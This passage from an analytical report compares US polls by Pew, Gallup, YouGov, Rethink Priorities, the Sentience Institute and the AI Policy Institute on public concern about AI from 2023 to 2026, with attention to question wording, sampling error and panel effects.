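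As "more harm than good" fell, "equal amounts" gained 6 points and "more good than harm" gained 3, so most of the shift was to the middle answer. These are net changes, and the surveys do not show how individuals changed their answers. Some people may have moved from "more harm" to "equal amounts" while others moved from "equal amounts" to "more good". In 2024, Gallup still found that more than twice as many people saw net harm as saw net good.

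Other answers in the same survey hardly changed. In both 2023 and 2024, three-quarters of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share with some or a lot of trust in businesses' use of AI rose from 21% to 23%, a change too small to distinguish from sampling noise. However, the share who did not trust businesses at all fell from 38% to 33%, a significant change, while the share who trusted them "not much" grew from about 41% to 44%. As with the harm question, people moved from the most negative answer to a milder one.

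Trust then improved more clearly in 2025, reaching 31%, a year after perceived harm fell. Because the two changed at different times, the Gallup survey as a whole does not show a single improvement in attitudes towards AI that began in 2024.

Perceived harm rose again in 2026, when Gallup found 39% seeing more harm than good, only a point below the 2023 figure. The 8-point rise would be statistically significant even if the 2026 wave had a 4-point margin of error. The share expecting job losses reached 79%, the highest in the series, and trust slipped to 27%. Adults under 30 changed most. The share of them seeing net harm rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

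Respondents' overall view of AI's effects returned almost exactly to its 2023 level, but they had come to think AI more capable. The share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car was 7 points lower than in 2023, and the share who thought it was worse at giving financial advice was 6 points lower.

### Why both results can be right

The most likely explanation is that Pew and Gallup were measuring different things. Pew asks how the spread of AI makes people feel, while Gallup asks people to judge its effects, so strictly speaking only Pew's question measures concern.

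A bookkeeper who in May 2023 knew about AI mainly from news reports of scams and lost jobs might have told Gallup that it did more harm than good. A year later, she might be using a chatbot to draft awkward letters to clients. Her view of the scams and lost jobs would be the same, but she would now see a benefit too, so she would change her answer to "equal amounts". Her answer to Pew would not change, because the thought of AI spreading further would still concern her more than it excited her.

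As her case shows, the share choosing "more harm than good" can fall because people see more good in AI, even if no one thinks it does less harm than before. The steady expectation of job losses supports this reading, because it comes from the same people in the same two weeks of interviews. If Americans had decided during the year that the dangers of AI were exaggerated, fewer should have expected it to destroy jobs. Gallup also found 85% of the 2024 respondents at least somewhat concerned about the use of AI in hiring decisions and 80% about its use for medical advice. A year later the figures were 83% and 78%, differences too small to count as a change.

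Pew's own surveys showed a similar shift a year later. In August 2024, 63% of adults said AI would never get to a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. By June 2025 only 54% said so, another 9-point drop, and almost all of the shift was to "not sure", which rose from 23% to 33%. Concern about AI in daily life barely changed between the same two surveys, going from 51% to 50%, so it can evidently hold steady while a harsh judgement about AI softens.

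Pew's concern figure was 12 points higher than Gallup's harm figure in 2023 and 20 points higher in 2024. If both panels represent the same public, at least a fifth of American adults in 2024 were more concerned than excited about AI but did not believe it did more harm than good.

### The answer options and the dates

The answer options probably widened the disagreement between the two polls. Neither question measures how strongly people hold their view, so a change shows up only when someone switches answers. A person who was terrified of AI in 2023 and slightly uneasy in 2024 could choose "more concerned than excited" both times. Pew's flat line is therefore good evidence that few people stopped being mainly concerned, but it reveals little about whether their concern became milder. Gallup's middle answer drew more people than Pew's in 2024 (56% against 38%), and people whose opinion is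 only slightly negative may switch to it easily. It is hard to say how much this contributed, because the questions also differ in substance.

The different starting dates may also explain the gap. Gallup's first wave came in May 2023, between the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction risk. Pew's 2023 wave began on 31 July. If alarm peaked in May and partly subsided over the summer, Gallup measured the fall from the peak, while Pew's flat stretch began after the peak had passed. Pew's data can't rule this out, because Pew took no reading between December 2022 and the end of July 2023. But the extinction statement appeared after Gallup's interviews and before Pew's, and it would probably have raised concern over the summer or at least slowed any decline. Even if some concern had faded by August, Pew's reading that month was still 14 points higher than in December.

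Pew also conducted its 2024 interviews three months after Gallup's, so concern could have dipped in the spring and recovered by August. That seems unlikely because Gallup's harm figure was still at its low in May 2025.

The later waves are a better test of whether the interview dates explain the disagreement. In 2025 the two pollsters interviewed people only about five weeks apart, so a difference in starting points should have mattered much less. Yet over the following year Gallup's harm figure rose by 8 points, while Pew's concern figure rose by 2, which is not significant. Gallup's figure had also moved in 2023–2024 while Pew's barely changed, although Gallup's fell that time. The dates may have contributed to the original disagreement, but the difference between the questions is the better explanation because it accounts for both periods.

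It does not cover everything, though. Among adults under 30, the two series have moved almost in step:

| Adults under 30 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Among young adults, concern in Pew's surveys and perceived harm in Gallup's both fell by 3 points in 2024, and both have risen steeply since. The samples of young adults are small enough that some of this agreement must be chance, but the changes are close in all three intervals. The surveys disagree almost entirely about people over 30. In that group, Gallup found that perceived harm fell by 10 or 11 points in 2024 and then, by the same calculation, rose by about 7 in 2026. Pew found that concern fell by about 2 points in 2024 and hardly changed in 2026.

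So the wording affects older adults' answers much more than younger adults', and neither pollster has explained why. Older people may have less settled opinions about what AI does because they interact with it less. Kennedy and colleagues found that 54% of adults aged 65 and over interacted with AI less than several times a week, compared with 26% of those under 30. But Gallup's biggest swing in 2024 was among people aged 45 to 59, not the oldest, so lack of contact can explain at most part of the age difference.

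## YouGov: concern about extinction fell through 2024 and then recovered

Pew and Gallup repeatedly ask about AI in general, so respondents could be thinking only of fake videos or lost jobs. But under the fatigue hypothesis, concern about extinction should have fallen the most. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction by AI fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in December 2024, then rose to 45% by April 2026.

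### The extinction question wave by wave

Respondents can say they are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. The table shows the combined share who answered "very" or "somewhat". The latest figure comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

| Interview dates | Respondents | Margin of error | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Apr 2023 | 20,810 | 0.9 (estimate) | 46% |
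| 20 Nov 2023 | 1,989 | 2.9 (estimate) | 43% |
| 14–18 Mar 2024 | 1,073 | 3.9 | 39% |
| 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 | 4 | 36% |
| 5–7 Mar 2025 | 1,132 | 4 | 37% |
| 27–30 Jun 2025 | 1,112 | 4 | 43% |
| 31 Mar–2 Apr 2026 | 1,099 | 3.8 | 45% |

The two estimated margins assume that weighting cost the 2023 polls as much precision as it cost the March 2024 poll. Combining the margins as before gives the gap that each comparison needs:

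| Comparison | Change in points | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 to Dec 2024 | −10 | 4.1 |
| Apr 2023 to Mar 2024 | −7 | 4.0 |
| Nov 2023 to Dec 2024 | −7 | 4.9 |
| Mar 2024 to Dec 2024 | −3 | 5.6 |
| Dec 2024 to Jun 2025 | +7 | 5.7 |
| Dec 2024 to Apr 2026 | +9 | 5.5 |
| Apr 2023 to Apr 2026 | −1 | 3.9 |

The 10-point fall from April 2023 to December 2024 is far larger than chance would usually produce. If opinion had not changed, fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of polls would show a gap that large. The fall from November 2023 to December 2024 is also well past the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance would produce a fall that large about one time in 200.

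The two waves from 2024 differ by only 3 points, which on its own is consistent with anything from a fall of almost 9 points during the year to a rise of almost 3. The claim that concern fell in 2024 therefore depends on starting from the November 2023 wave, and 4 points of the 7-point drop since then had already happened by mid-March. A steady decline of half a point a month from April 2023 would have given 42%, 40% and 36% in the next three waves, and YouGov found 43%, 39% and 36%. A drop over the winter followed by no change would fit nearly as well.

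YouGov (2025) described the 37% in March 2025 as little changed from December. The 6-point rise over the next three months is only just larger than the 5.7 points needed for statistical significance, so the June 2025 wave alone was weak evidence of a recovery. The April 2026 wave makes the case much stronger.

### Fewer concerned, more unsure

The share who are concerned can fall because people stop being concerned or because they stop giving an opinion. Five of the waves can be broken down like this:

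| Wave | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure | Concerned, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | 46% | 40% | 13% | 53% |
| Nov 2023 | 43% | 47% | 11% | 48% |
| Mar 2024 | 39% | 44% | 16% | 47% |
| Mar 2025 | 37% | 49% | 15% | 43% |
| Apr 2026 | 45% | 38% | 18% | 54% |

Between November 2023 and March 2024, the shares of people who were concerned and unconcerned both fell, and the "not sure" share grew by 5 points, more than chance would easily produce. Among people who gave an opinion, concern hardly changed over that winter. It had dropped by 5 or 6 points between April and November 2023, and it dropped by another 4 between March 2024 and March 2025.

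Leaving out respondents who were unsure is not obviously the better method, because someone who moves from "somewhat concerned" to "not sure" has presumably become a little less concerned. But the choice affects when the fall appears to have happened. With the unsure left out, the fall during 2023 is statistically significant, and the fall from November 2023 to March 2025 is just short of significance (5 points, when 5.3 were needed). Concern about extinction was clearly lower at the end of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, but it is much less certain how much of that fall happened in 2024.

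### Short polls in 2023, long questionnaires later

YouGov took the first two readings in one-day polls of US adults and the later ones in long questionnaires for adult citizens. The change in population matters little, but what respondents read before reaching the question could have affected their answers more.

YouGov later explained that the extinction question was the last of three in its April 2023 poll. The first was about how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The second was about a pause in AI development and quoted the open letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press reasonably objected that this could have made people more likely to say they were concerned.

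YouGov responded within days with a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens. The new poll dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about the pause to after the one about extinction. It also began by asking about the end of humanity in general, and presented AI as one of nine possible causes. Respondents said how likely each cause was, and only those who did not call extinction by AI impossible then said how concerned they were about it. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

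That is reassuring, though not conclusive. An opening question about the end of humanity may have raised concern by about as much as removing the mention of profound risks lowered it, and a poll of 1,000 people could easily miss a 3-point difference. The second poll is useful mainly because it surveyed the same population as the later waves and asked the question without first presenting an alarming letter. Concern still fell 10 points between this poll and December 2024, and a drop of 5 or 6 points would have been enough to indicate a real fall.

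The later questionnaires also differed from each other. In March 2024, YouGov asked about extinction last, after questions about trust, regulation and whether AI would become smarter than people. A year later, YouGov again asked about extinction last, but right after a list of 15 specific worries, including deepfakes and harmful weapons. If reading such a list makes people more anxious, the March 2025 figure of 37% slightly overstates concern relative to 2024.

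The recovery looks sound in this respect, because the April 2026 questionnaire included the same kind of list. Concern rose by 8 points from March 2025 to April 2026, more than the 5.5 points needed. However, shortly before the extinction question, the 2026 respondents also answered questions about conscious machines and about trusting AI with decisions to use deadly force, which may explain some of the rise.

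Another weakness is that YouGov has no reading from before the pause letter. It took its first within weeks of the letter, so the 46% may have been a brief spike. If so, part of the later fall was a return to normal, and the recovery to 45% three years later is more interesting than the fall.

### What people mean by "concerned" about extinction

The question leaves open whether people are reporting how likely they find extinction by AI or how dreadful. The second April 2023 poll is the best evidence on this, because YouGov asked about both for each of the nine causes. Six of them show how the two can differ:

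| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

For AI, the share of people who thought extinction likely nearly matches the share who were concerned about it, which suggests that likelihood accounts for much of the concern. But these are totals, and the two groups need not be the same people. At least a fifth of the public, for example, thought an act of God could well end humanity but was not concerned about it.

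Naming a specific cause of extinction also seems to raise concern. Early in the same poll, before any cause had come up, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were later concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Humanity can't be more likely to end in one specific way than to end in any way at all. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In a later survey about technology as a whole, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below the 45% who were concerned about AI in April 2026. That gap is within the noise, but people reasoning strictly about risk would have put the broader danger higher.

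The level of concern is hard to interpret. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for pandemics and 22% for asteroids. So the 43% who were concerned in June must have included many people who didn't think AI was among the leading threats.

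The trend is less vulnerable than the level to people who answer only according to how terrible human extinction would be. YouGov has kept the core wording, and extinction presumably seemed just as terrible in 2024 as in 2023. These people should therefore give the same answer every time, which would make the series move less. The shift probably came from people who had changed their minds about how likely extinction was, or for whom the idea had become less vivid.

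If people changed their minds about how likely extinction was, they were not simply revising their view of how intelligent AI would become. In March 2024, 58% of YouGov's respondents thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. The share was 60% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026. Between March 2025 and April 2026, concern about extinction rose by 8 points while belief in superhuman AI fell by 6, which fits poorly with the idea that concern about extinction follows belief in AI progress.

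### Expected effects on society

YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. This series begins in March 2024 and has more readings since then than the extinction series. YouGov's April 2025 poll is *AI Uses* (2025), and its January 2026 poll is *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

| Interview dates | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 14–18 Mar 2024 | 27% | 42% |
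| 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 35% | 34% |
| 5–7 Mar 2025 | 30% | 40% |
| 23–25 Apr 2025 | 36% | 41% |
| 27–30 Jun 2025 | 26% | 47% |
| 8–11 Aug 2025 | 32% | 45% |
| 8–10 Jan 2026 | 26% | 49% |
| 31 Mar–2 Apr 2026 | 31% | 46% |

Negative answers fell by 8 points between March and December 2024, from a starting point of 42%, which is more than the 5.6 points needed for statistical significance. YouGov's other two polls from the same week in March had higher negative shares, 44% and 47%. Averaging all three March polls makes the fall 10 points and lowers the threshold to 4.6. Unlike the extinction question, this series therefore shows a significant fall within 2024.

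Concern then rose by as much as it had fallen. In its article on the June 2025 wave, YouGov (2025) described a steady increase in negative views from 34% to 47%. The increase over six months is clear, but "steady" is an overstatement, because positive answers jumped to 36% in April before dropping to 26%. By the spring of 2026, negative answers led positive ones by 15 points, the same margin as in March 2024.

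Opinion had become more intense, though. The share expecting very negative effects rose from 18% in mid-March 2024 to 24% two years later, somewhat more than the 4 or 5 points needed. The gap between age groups had also closed. In the poll of 18–21 March 2024, 29% of adults under 30 and 56% of those aged 65 and over expected negative effects. In April 2026, 44% of both groups did. The rise among young adults matches Pew's and Gallup's findings, although YouGov's samples of young people are small.

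The recovery did not extend to every worry. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share very concerned about AI replacing human jobs went from 48% to 45%, which is not a statistically significant change. Over the same period, the share very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% to 57%, and the share very concerned about AI worsening mental health problems rose from 33% to 43%. These were the biggest of 15 changes, and they are just large enough to be statistically significant after accounting for the number of comparisons.

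### The unusually cheerful December poll

Concern was low on nearly every question in YouGov's December 2024 wave. 22% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on their own lives, down from 27% in March, and 27% expected negative effects on the economy, down from 33%. These simultaneous falls don't strongly confirm that the public mood had improved, because the same 1,110 people answered all the questions, and a sample that happened to contain too many optimists would lower every figure.

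In the next wave, which used a new sample in March 2025, the negative share was back up to 40% for society and 28% for people's own lives, close to where both had been a year earlier. Concern about extinction stayed low, at 37%. The fall in concern about extinction therefore appears in two separate samples, while the drop to 34% for society appears only in the December poll. The drop for society may have been real but short, or the December sample may have exaggerated it.

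Responses to one YouGov question hardly changed. Respondents choose from a list all the feelings they have about advances in AI. The share choosing "concerned" was 49% in March 2024, 46% in December, and 47% in both March 2025 and April 2026. The share choosing "cautious" stayed at 53% or 54% throughout. On this broad description of their feelings, YouGov's respondents were as steady as Pew's, even in the poll where their expectations were most optimistic.

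### Effects so far are a different series

YouGov asked a separate question about the effects AI is already having on society. The share giving a negative answer was 35% in June 2023, 36% in March 2024 and 28% in December 2024.

Mixing this series with the one on future effects can hide a real change in opinion, as well as suggest a false rise in concern, as YouGov's March 2024 article did. Someone who compared the 35% from June 2023 with the 34% who expected negative future effects in December 2024 would conclude that opinion had not moved in 18 months. When the same question is compared over time, the negative share fell by 7 points, more than the 5.7 needed for a statistically significant difference between two ordinary YouGov polls.

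When the two questions are tracked separately, the share of negative answers to each fell by 8 points from March to December 2024. The negative share for present effects had barely moved before March, so if the December sample can be trusted, people's view of AI's social effects improved after March.

### Workers' concern about their own jobs

Concern about losing one's own job to AI, or having hours or pay cut, changed less. YouGov (2024) reported the readings from July 2023 to August 2024 and called them steady. The table shows them alongside the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry.

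| Wave | Very or somewhat concerned about own job | Expect fewer jobs in own industry |
|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | — | 29% |
| Jul 2023 | 35% | 41% |
| Mar 2024 | 35% | 43% |
| Aug 2024 | 34% | 48% |
| Dec 2024 | 28% | — |
| Jun 2025 | 35% | 31% |
| Apr 2026 | 36% | 41% |

YouGov listed the earlier readings in its June 2025 article but left out the 28% from December 2024 without saying so. Including it makes the series less smooth but doesn't establish a fall. The readings cover only people with jobs, about half of each sample, so a change needs to reach roughly 7 or 8 points to stand out from sampling noise, and the drop from August was 6. The December poll was also low on almost every other question.

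The contrast with extinction is only suggestive evidence for the fatigue hypothesis, which would predict it because a chatbot that can draft a client's letter threatens some jobs without any further progress. Concern about extinction fell by 7 points from April 2023 to March 2024, while concern about one's own job did not change from July 2023 to March 2024. Because the samples included so few workers, the margin of error on the difference between those two trends is between 8 and 9 points. Job concern could have fallen by nearly as much as concern about extinction without YouGov detecting it.

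The extinction question may also be a poor guide to how people see AI's effect on work. Workers became less pessimistic about their industries while concern about extinction was recovering. The share who expected fewer jobs in their industry reached 48% in August 2024 and then fell to 31% by June 2025, a drop far larger than chance would explain, but concern about their own jobs was almost the same at both dates.

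Wording affects these results too. In August 2025, YouGov asked workers how worried they were about AI's impact on their current job, and 22% were very or fairly worried, compared with 35% who were concerned about losing work or pay in June. Of everyone who had not retired, 35% were worried about their future career.

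## Surveys by advocacy and research groups

Three nonprofit groups with a declared interest in AI also survey Americans about it. Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute each repeated questions in 2024 that they had asked before, and both found more unease, while Gallup's and YouGov's respondents seemed to be getting less worried. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published the most striking percentages, but its 2024 polls provide almost no evidence about change.

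### Rethink Priorities and worry in daily life

Rethink Priorities does research for charities and donors trying to do as much good as possible with their money, many of whom consider AI one of the gravest risks to humanity. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, funded the 2024 survey in Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*.

Rethink Priorities wrote its question about worry in April 2023 because answers to YouGov's extinction question don't show whether people are actually anxious. It asked how much, in their daily lives, people worry about the negative effects of AI on their own life and on society more broadly. The answers, in percentages, were:

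| Wave | Respondents | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2,444 | 27 | 44 | 21 | about 8 |
| June 2023 | 2,407 | 24 | 44 | 24 | about 8 |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 19 | 41 | 27 | 14 |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 19 | 37 | 29 | about 15 |

The share who worried little or not at all fell from 72% in April 2023 (summed before rounding) to 68% in June, 60% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. Sampling error can't explain the 12-point drop between April 2023 and 2024. Even if weighting had halved each sample's effective size, a drop of a little over 3 points would have been enough to rule it out. Most people still reported little or no worry, though, and in 2024 only one in seven worried a lot or more.

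A single cut-off between "only a little bit" and "a fair amount" doesn't capture changes elsewhere on the scale, so Rethink Priorities also reports the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one wave worries more than a randomly chosen person from another, with ties counted as half. A value of .50 means that neither wave's respondents tended to be more worried.

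Suppose a survey reaches three people in each of two years and scores "not at all" as 1, "only a little bit" as 2 and "a fair amount" as 3. The first year's scores are 1, 2 and 2, and the second year's are 1, 2 and 3. Comparing everyone in the second year with everyone in the first makes nine pairs:

- The person who scored 3 is more worried than all three people from the first year, which counts as 3.
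- The person who scored 2 is more worried than one of them and ties with two, which counts as 2.
- The person who scored 1 ties with one and is less worried than the other two, which counts as 0.5.

The total is 5.5 out of 9, so the probability of superiority is .61.

For the real surveys, the values are:

| Later wave | Compared with | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | April 2023 | .52 |
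| 2024 | April 2023 | .58 |
| 2024 | June 2023 | .56 |
| 2025 | April 2023 | .59 |
| 2025 | June 2023 | .57 |
| 2025 | 2024 | .51 |

Rethink Priorities' write-up of its 2025 wave misinterprets .57 and .59 as meaning that 57% to 59% of adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The statistic compares different people and includes half of the ties. If one person from April 2023 is paired at random with one from 2024, the published percentages imply that the person from 2024 was more worried in about 43% of pairs and less worried in 28%, and that the two gave the same answer in 29%. The whole change could have come from as few as 12% of adults raising their answers. Rethink Priorities also described the increase as "modest but reliable", which is accurate about its size.

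The increase did not come immediately after the warnings of 2023. Rethink Priorities ran its second poll on 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement, and found almost the same level of worry as in April. The value of .52 was consistent with no change.

Worry then hardly changed between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. The value of .51 had an uncertainty range of .50 to .52. Agreement that AI could pose a significant danger to humanity was also essentially the same in both surveys, at 1.2 in 2025 on a scale from −3 to +3. YouGov's unusually optimistic December poll fell between the two surveys, so any real improvement in the public mood that winter was not visible in these answers by early spring.

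Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later in 2025 to find out whether worry had levelled off, but it has apparently not published any results. The series therefore can't show whether worry was part of the rebound that Gallup and YouGov found in 2025 and 2026.

These results are also in some tension with Gallup's for 2024. In the April 2023 poll, worry was more closely related to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting extinction or superhuman AI. Gallup found that far fewer people saw net harm in the spring of 2024 than a year earlier, so one might expect worry to have fallen too. People may have come to see more benefits in AI while thinking about its dangers more often, or Rethink Priorities may have surveyed different sorts of people in 2024.

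### The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute studies how people treat nonhuman minds and wants society to be ready for AI systems that might be able to suffer. Its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is mainly about whether people think AI has feelings and deserves protection, but a few questions are about danger. The institute ran the main survey in November–December 2021, April–May 2023, and November–December 2024. It ran a supplementary survey with different questions between May and July 2023.

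The institute recruits these samples through Ipsos and several other commercial panels, whose members signed up themselves, and matches respondents to the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. It describes the samples as nationally representative, but they are not random samples like Pew's. It has recruited in much the same way for each wave and excludes anyone who took part in an earlier one, as *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* explains. That makes AIMS better suited to measuring change than most opt-in surveys.

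Respondents said whether AI "may be harmful" to three groups of people. Agreement rose on all three between 2021 and 2023:

| AI may be harmful to | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results with those of 2021. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only nine significant changes, including the increase in perceived threat.

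The institute combines the three items into an index of perceived threat, which averaged 4.72 in the 2024 wave. That average can't be compared with the percentages above, so these figures show a rise in perceived threat only up to spring 2023.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI is clearer evidence about 2024. Among people with an opinion, it rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The 2023–2024 increase is borderline significant, since samples of this size need a gap of slightly more than 4 points. The 2021–2023 increase was no stronger statistically, and it was no longer significant after the institute corrected for multiple tests. The 8-point rise across all three waves is well beyond sampling noise.

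The change in support also depends on which 2023 survey is used as the starting point. The main survey is the proper comparison because it had the same questions as the 2024 wave. The supplementary survey also included the question about a ban and found 69.5% in favour, which would mean that support fell by 3 or 4 points in 2024. But it had many more questions about risks to humans, which may have made respondents warier.

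The main survey also took place between March's open letter and early summer, when public alarm was supposedly highest. The 2024 wave coincided with the lowest point in YouGov's extinction series. If the public had generally lost interest in AI's dangers between those dates, support for a ban should have dropped.

Support for a ban on sentient AI is an indirect measure of concern about risk. Someone may favour a ban to protect people from machines, or to prevent machines from suffering. In 2023, about two-thirds of respondents also wanted to ban robot–human hybrids and the use of AI to enhance humans. Some of the support for banning sentient AI therefore probably reflects a general dislike of blurring the line between people and machines, and that dislike could grow even if fear of extinction declined.

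### Ipsos and Prolific respondents compared

In late 2024 the Sentience Institute also gave its questionnaire to a second sample, from Prolific, the website that Rethink Priorities had used in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,099 respondents from the usual panels (the "Ipsos" sample) with 1,510 from Prolific. The researchers used Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for some demographic groups.

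| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat, average score | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| None of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Respondents from Prolific were more educated and more liberal than those from Ipsos, and much more familiar with AI. They also saw AI as less of a threat, by 0.30 points after weighting (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44).

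If those background differences caused the gap, a pollster could correct for them by giving some respondents more weight. The researchers tested this with a decomposition, which estimates how much of a gap between two groups would disappear if they had the same mix of measured characteristics. Making the samples alike would have widened the gap in perceived threat by about 40%, because Prolific users' age, politics, income and experience of AI predicted that they would feel slightly more threatened than the Ipsos sample. Prolific users were therefore calmer about AI for reasons the survey didn't measure.

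Using its usual panels, the institute found that support for a ban rose from 62% to 66% in 2024. If it had switched to Prolific for that wave, it would have reported a fall to 57%.

### How much of the rise in worry came from a change of panel

Rethink Priorities moved from Prolific, where it recruited respondents for both of its 2023 polls, to CloudResearch, a company that draws on several online panels, for its 2024 respondents. If Prolific users are unusually unworried about AI, this change would have raised the reported level of worry even without any change in public opinion.

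The AIMS comparison gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The standard error and sample sizes imply that individual scores on the threat index had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the 0.30-point gap between the samples is just under a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, this gap corresponds to a probability of superiority of about .55. Rethink Priorities found probabilities of .58 between April 2023 and 2024, and .56 between June 2023 and 2024.

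The same shift can be applied to the share of people who worry little or not at all:

| Starting poll | Share worrying little or not at all | After the shift, with no change in opinion | Actual share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| June 2023 | 68% | 61% | 60% |

On this estimate, the change of panel could account for about half of the rise in worry since April 2023 and nearly all of the rise since June. The confidence interval around the AIMS gap is wide and would put the adjusted April figure anywhere from 63% to 69%. Even at 63%, the change of panel would not explain all of the increase since April. The interval also includes a panel effect large enough to turn the rise since June into a slight fall.

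This calculation is only a guide, because it uses a gap in perceived threat to correct answers about daily worry, and nobody has compared Prolific with CloudResearch on either question. The gap may also have been different in 2023, before Prolific users had spent another year and a half with chatbots. Rethink Priorities adjusted both results for age, education, income, party and other characteristics, but the AIMS decomposition suggests that such adjustments would do little to remove the problem.

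Careless answering may have added to the rise. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities kept 2,444 of the 2,523 people it sampled. In 2024, 8,034 people started the survey, but only 4,890 remained after Rethink Priorities excluded those who quit, failed attention checks or looked like bots. People who answer at random choose rare answers too often. If one in ten of the remaining respondents had answered at random, the share worrying "nearly all the time" would have risen by about 2 points, close to the reported increase from under 1% to 3%, and the share worrying little would have fallen by 3 points. One in ten is a pessimistic guess, since the checks caught people who repeatedly claimed to know of things that Rethink Priorities had made up.

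The surveys probably understate the rise in concern because their questionnaires differed. Both 2023 polls were entirely about AI and presented respondents with either the pause letter or the extinction statement, while the 2024 survey was mostly about charities and giving. If reading about AI danger makes people report more worry, this difference slightly inflated the 2023 figures.

Worry in daily life therefore probably did not fall between spring 2023 and summer 2024, and it may well have risen by a few points. The published 12-point change is not a reliable measure of the trend. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 may be sounder, but the panel for the 2025 wave is not named in the write-up.

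### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is the most open of the three groups about wanting to change policy. In the August 2023 press release announcing its launch, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it described its role as to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to put pressure on lawmakers. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 voters for it from 18 to 21 July, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In that poll, 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% speeding it up, while 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited.

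The most quoted finding was that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The release gives that figure at the top but 86% in its list of results. The three-point difference does not matter for most purposes, but it is as large as some of the changes in opinion that people try to detect.

The word "could" also makes the statement easy to accept. A voter who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand can agree with it, so only a remarkable change in public opinion would lower agreement much.

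To test whether concern fell in 2024, AIPI would have needed to repeat one of these questions that year. The press releases for three of its polls report no repeat:

| Poll | Respondents | Margin of error | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2024 | 1,021 | 5.1 | Candidates' positions on regulating AI |
| 25–26 March 2024 | 1,114 | 5.1 | AI with both helpful and harmful uses |
| 1–5 June 2024 | 1,481 | 5.0 | Ways of regulating the most advanced AI |

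In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* found that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI, while 24% preferred one who favours a hands-off policy. In March, its *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reported that 59% considered AI a uniquely powerful technology that would dramatically change society. A second *New Poll* in June covered safety rules and certification, and another poll late that month, reported by TIME, concerned competition with China. These results suggest that voters were wary of AI in 2024, but none shows whether they were more or less wary than in 2023.

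The polls were too imprecise to detect small changes in opinion reliably. If the margins of error include the effect of weighting, the January poll was only as precise as a random sample of about 370 people. Responses to a repeated question would have had to shift by about 6 points from July 2023 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Comparing poll questions that only sound alike can be misleading. In July 2023, voters preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up by nine to one. That December, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, they agreed by two to one that the government should make sure companies don't go too fast. The smaller margin is not good evidence that public caution fell, because the December question also brought in people's views about government.

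AIPI's own website could mislead in the opposite direction, because a visitor could easily take its old figures for current ones. In mid-November 2026, the AI Policy Institute's home page still showed results from a poll taken more than three years earlier, in which 83% expected a possible catastrophe, 62% were concerned and 21% were excited. The page also listed 82% as preferring to slow down AI development, with the same 8% for speeding it up.

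The original figure was 72%. It appears in the 2023 release, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported it at the time. The 82% is almost certainly a copying error, perhaps from the 82% of voters in the same poll who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The wrong figure was already circulating by the summer of 2024, when TIME repeated it as an earlier finding. Treating the two figures as results from separate polls would create a false 10-point rise in support for slowing down, about twice the gap needed for statistical significance.

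### Sponsor effects

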